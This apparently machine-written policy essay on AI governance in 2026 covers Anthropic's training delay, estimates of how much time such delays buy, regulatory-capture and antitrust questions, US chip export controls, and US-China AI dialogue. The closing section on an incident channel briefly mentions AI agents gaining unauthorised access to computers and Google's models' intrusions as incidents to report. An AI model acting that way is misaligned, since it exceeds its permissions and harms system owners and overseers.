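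Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for delaying the training of its latest AI model. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, so the rise does not show that investors rewarded the delay.

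### How much time the measures would buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of such delays using a model of AI progress that he built with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. He found that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait after every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

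A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. A repeated wait slows the process by which each model speeds up work on the next, while delaying a single training run causes only one delay.

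Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years, while America's lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months by Amodei's own estimate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China raced anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

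Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety problem will take to solve. American developers could perhaps slow down without an agreement with China if a year of extra work would be enough, but not if it would take ten years, even if Chinese developers slowed somewhat too.

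### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic has a commercial motive. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies get a regulator to serve their interests, for example by writing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He said that models would wait in a queue while China won, and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

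The economic part of this argument is reasonable. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares in November, so it can pay for auditors and wait 90 days more easily than a company trying to catch up. Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so small companies would be exempt until they came close to competing with the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, adds that Amodei gives much attention to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who could block it.

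Some of Amodei's positions fit the accusation poorly. He opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas a company seeking protection would probably want a single lenient federal rule. However, Tech Trenches cites a Politico report that a draft bill Anthropic promoted in October would have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic official said the company would change that part.

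The journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. A company can be sincere and still benefit from a rule, which may be a good rule anyway. It would be more useful to ask whether the rule lowers the risk enough to justify the loss of competition, and whether the government could achieve the same result with less burden on new companies.

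### What competition law allows

In September, David Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company acting alone does not need permission to delay its own product, and Anthropic delayed one of its own two months later. Rivals that agree to delay together face a legal difficulty, because American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade.

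Courts and officials have reason to be suspicious of agreements among AI developers. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. An agreement in AI could similarly protect the leading developers from having to improve their products. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article in The Patriot Post, accused the companies of wanting to suspend the law so they could "form a cartel".

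Developers who jointly agreed not to train models beyond a certain capability might not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by citing safety. In 1978 a professional society told the Supreme Court that it had forbidden engineers to compete on price because cheap work would be dangerous. The court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself threatened public safety. The White House accord would not necessarily protect developers either, since the court had ruled in 1940 that informal approval from officials does not make an illegal agreement lawful.

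Competition law still allows companies to jointly ask Congress for a speed limit, and if Congress passed one, they would be obeying a statute rather than making a private agreement. They can usually develop technical standards together if they do not use them to exclude competitors. Each company can also publish frameworks and admit evaluators on its own. Competition law is therefore a real obstacle to OpenAI's shared limits if companies adopted them by private agreement, but much less of an obstacle to Amodei's proposed legislation.

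The US government can also protect some agreements without a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, federal officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement and give the companies in it a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether officials could use the same power to slow a technology, since Congress wrote the act mainly to increase production. If they tried, they would need to let the companies discuss training and safeguards but forbid them to discuss prices or divide up customers.

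## What states have done about AI

The Defense Production Act could protect an agreement among American companies, but it would not bind a company in China. Only the American and Chinese governments can arrange for developers in both countries to slow down or follow the same rules. Since 2022 they have set two kinds of precedent. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China has retaliated and built more of its own. Officials from both countries have also met to discuss the dangers of AI, often within days of a new restriction.

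### Chip controls and their gaps

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation. The limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions of its best chips with slower connections and sold those in China. In October 2023 the department closed this loophole by measuring computing power relative to chip size instead. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

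Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, which created TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that Chinese companies accounted for much of the new capacity.

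In January 2025 President Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it kept the older controls on China (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals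 about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2,048 chips, each with about the same computing power as an H100, to train its V3 model in 2024. Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore rent little more than a third of that computing power in one data centre.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so they have until about 17 February 2027.

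Officials described the new rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". The department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that this support showed the department thought it needed a new law. Officials now say that the rule of October 2023 already forbade such rentals, because it restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China. This reading would make the ban retroactive. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is sceptical of it, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service.

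If the courts accept the department's reading, a phrase written in 2023 will have let officials act without waiting for Congress. This would be a clear case of one AI control making the next one easier. But a government that had always meant to keep computing power from China would also have closed each gap as it appeared. Events mattered too, since the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid a scandal over alleged Chinese spying.

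### What remains when a control is lifted

Two governments can reverse these steps when each has something the other wants. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. After trade talks, both governments suspended their measures for a year. The American rule had been in force for six weeks (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

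The effects of an export control can be harder to reverse than the control itself. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that earlier rules had kept out. Yet in November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed "a paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese buyers are passing up a better foreign chip, perhaps because they fear that Washington will cut them off again. But China was subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so the controls are only part of the explanation.

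The controls have also given some Americans an interest in keeping them. In the five countries that now need licences, the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Democrats are pressing for stricter enforcement, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Nvidia has the opposite interest because the controls reduce its sales.

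Officials now give more reasons for the controls than they did in 2022. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because they provide the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. The original military concern remains, but a policy with several justifications can continue after one of them no longer applies, as the Manhattan Project did when Germany fell behind.

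In June 2026, the Commerce Department went beyond controls on chips and ordered restrictions on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, which led the company to suspend them. A government that can have a model withdrawn to keep it from foreigners could also have one withdrawn because it is dangerous, so this precedent could help either competition or restraint.

### The first talks

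In November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration set no limits on AI, but it established that China could take part in discussions of these risks. Later that month Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

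Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева* reported that China called the discussion constructive but noted its objection to American restrictions on its AI industry. The United States, in its own account, mentioned concerns about China's misuse of AI. The two governments issued no joint statement.

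That November, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary contained a similar statement, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement apparently did not come out of the Geneva talks, which are not thought to have covered nuclear decisions. Washington gave up little by agreeing, since the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022.

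The wider summits lost their focus on safety. The organisers of the 2025 meeting in Paris called it the AI Action Summit, and China signed its declaration but the United States and Britain refused. Some institutions from the Bletchley period lasted longer. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests frontier models. This fits Pierson's view that organisations tend to persist after the political interest that created them has faded.

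### Talks and restrictions side by side

| Cooperative step | What happened to trade and technology at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | The United States had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | The United States announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips the same day |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | About two weeks later, the United States restricted more chip technology and China banned exports of gallium and germanium to it |
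| Agreement to open a dialogue, May 2026 | The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing AI technology |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027 |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | The rule on rented computing took effect the same day |

The talks continued despite new restrictions but did not prevent them. Tensions over Taiwan have disrupted communication more. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made limited use of it. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way when tension is highest.

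### The dialogue of 2026

Little cooperation followed the Lima statement until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House's list of results covered trade, rare earths and Iran but did not mention AI, according to The Telegraph India's summary, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal*.

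The agreement in May led to further steps. On 20 September, American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents.

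The two governments' accounts agree on the channel but differ on other points, including its name. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries would use Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

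Reports also differed on when the dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said officials had held the first session during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* described the November talks as the first.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' existing trade talks. It was easy to set up because the officials already knew each other and met regularly, but a breakdown in trade talks could interrupt it. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce expires on 10 January and that Trump and Xi are due to meet before then at the G20 summit in Miami.

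Bessent has two roles that may conflict. He leads the American side of the dialogue, and the Commerce Department said his Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the November chip rule. He could trade looser controls for cooperation on safety, but Chinese officials may suspect his safety proposals are another way to hold China back.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, Trump told reporters that the two countries would have "joint guardrails", but added that "whoever wins SI wins".

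The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi saying that the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it did not mention a military agreement. Xi had said much the same at the White House in September. He may have agreed to more in private, but China would have less to explain if it later broke a promise that only an American official had announced.

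Bessent's description also contains two standards, one requiring human involvement in every military decision and the other only in major actions. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might be forbidden under the first but is probably allowed under the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

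The understanding resembles the Lima statement but covers more than nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement may have made the later one easier by giving officials a phrase that both governments had already accepted. That would also suggest that the norm survived a change of American president. But keeping humans in control is an obvious position for any government, and the reported remarks by Bessent and Xi do not refer to Lima. Records of the negotiations would show whether officials started from the earlier text.

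The newer understanding covers more than the 2024 commitment but is weaker in form, because both governments published the 2024 commitment. Military plans have not obviously changed. On 30 September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

### A foundation or a limit

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told the US government broadcaster VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Analysts likewise told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the working groups from the September summit were valuable because they could stop disputes from escalating.

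Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also doubts that summits will change America's decision to compete.

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib drew the opposite conclusion about a close race. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may want to run, but two runners who start level should prefer to cancel the race.

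Suppose, for illustration, that a country values dominance at 100, sharing the technology at 70 and being dominated at 0. It prefers to share unless its chance of winning a race is above 70 per cent. If the United States and China each have an even chance, both prefer to share. If the United States has an 80 per cent chance, it prefers to race, while China still prefers to share. Chip controls that raised the US chance of winning would therefore make the United States less interested in an agreement.

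The countries must also agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, both will race, even though they cannot both be right. McGuire's point that China believes it can catch up is therefore compatible with the footrace argument. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory at the frontier, which would also require the United States to share the computing power that its controls are meant to deny China.

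The record since May slightly supports Sisson's view, because each meeting set up the next. But while the number of agreements has grown, they have not become much more demanding. If McGuire is right, the two countries will keep meeting regularly without making any commitment that requires either to give something up. A shared testing standard or a limit on a particular military use would be evidence against his view.

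### What China is trying to build

Chinese leaders say they want to lead the world in AI, but that need not mean reaching superintelligence first. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI use by people and businesses, including more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. China has also sought influence abroad, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). These policies resemble what Asia Society called a platform race more than a race to build superintelligence first.

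Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than the government's official plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company aims to build artificial general intelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of eventually developing superintelligence. The government supports these companies and could adopt their aims, so official plans are an incomplete guide to what China will build.

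The small number of H200 orders is useful evidence of how urgently China is pursuing superintelligence. A government determined to get there as soon as possible would probably want its companies to buy every powerful chip they could. If Beijing is discouraging purchases to help its own chipmakers, it seems willing to give up some speed for self-sufficiency. However, Chinese companies may have ordered few H200s because they could rent better chips abroad. The November rule makes renting harder, so a sharp rise in orders during 2027 would weaken the case that China is not in a hurry.

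Public statements about safety are weaker evidence than actions. A government that is behind has a reason to call for restraint whether or not it fears the technology, because a slower leader is easier to catch. American officials would learn more from whether China delays or restricts a capable Chinese model when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

### How to tell whether the incident channel works

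The two governments announced the channel without saying when it would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November Bessent said they were establishing it so that either country could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

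The first sign of progress would be a threshold for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face might meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give officials more practice but would also require them to reveal more about their companies' weaknesses.

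Governments cannot report incidents they do not know about. Triolo said that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and that the channel would probably need technical staff. Google's delay in disclosing its models' intrusions shows why voluntary reports may not be enough.

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments agreed on five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is a useful model for AI. It covers accidents that could spread significant radiation across a border, and lists the information a country must provide, including the time, place and nature of the accident. Each member must also name a contact who is always available. A similar agreement on AI would be more convincing than another general promise to communicate.

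A warning must also be believable. Suppose China detects an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would report 90 per cent of accidents within an hour, but would also falsely claim an accident within an hour of 30 per cent of attacks, a prompt report should raise China's estimate of the chance of an accident to 75 per cent. If Washington would claim an accident as often after attacks as after accidents, China learns nothing from the report. Instructions for stopping the agent would be more persuasive than an apology, because an attacker would be reluctant to provide them.

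The strongest evidence would be a first notification about something the other country had not already discovered. Silence could mean either that no serious incident had occurred or that officials had chosen not to report one. Regular drills would help show whether a quiet channel still worked. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour for this reason.
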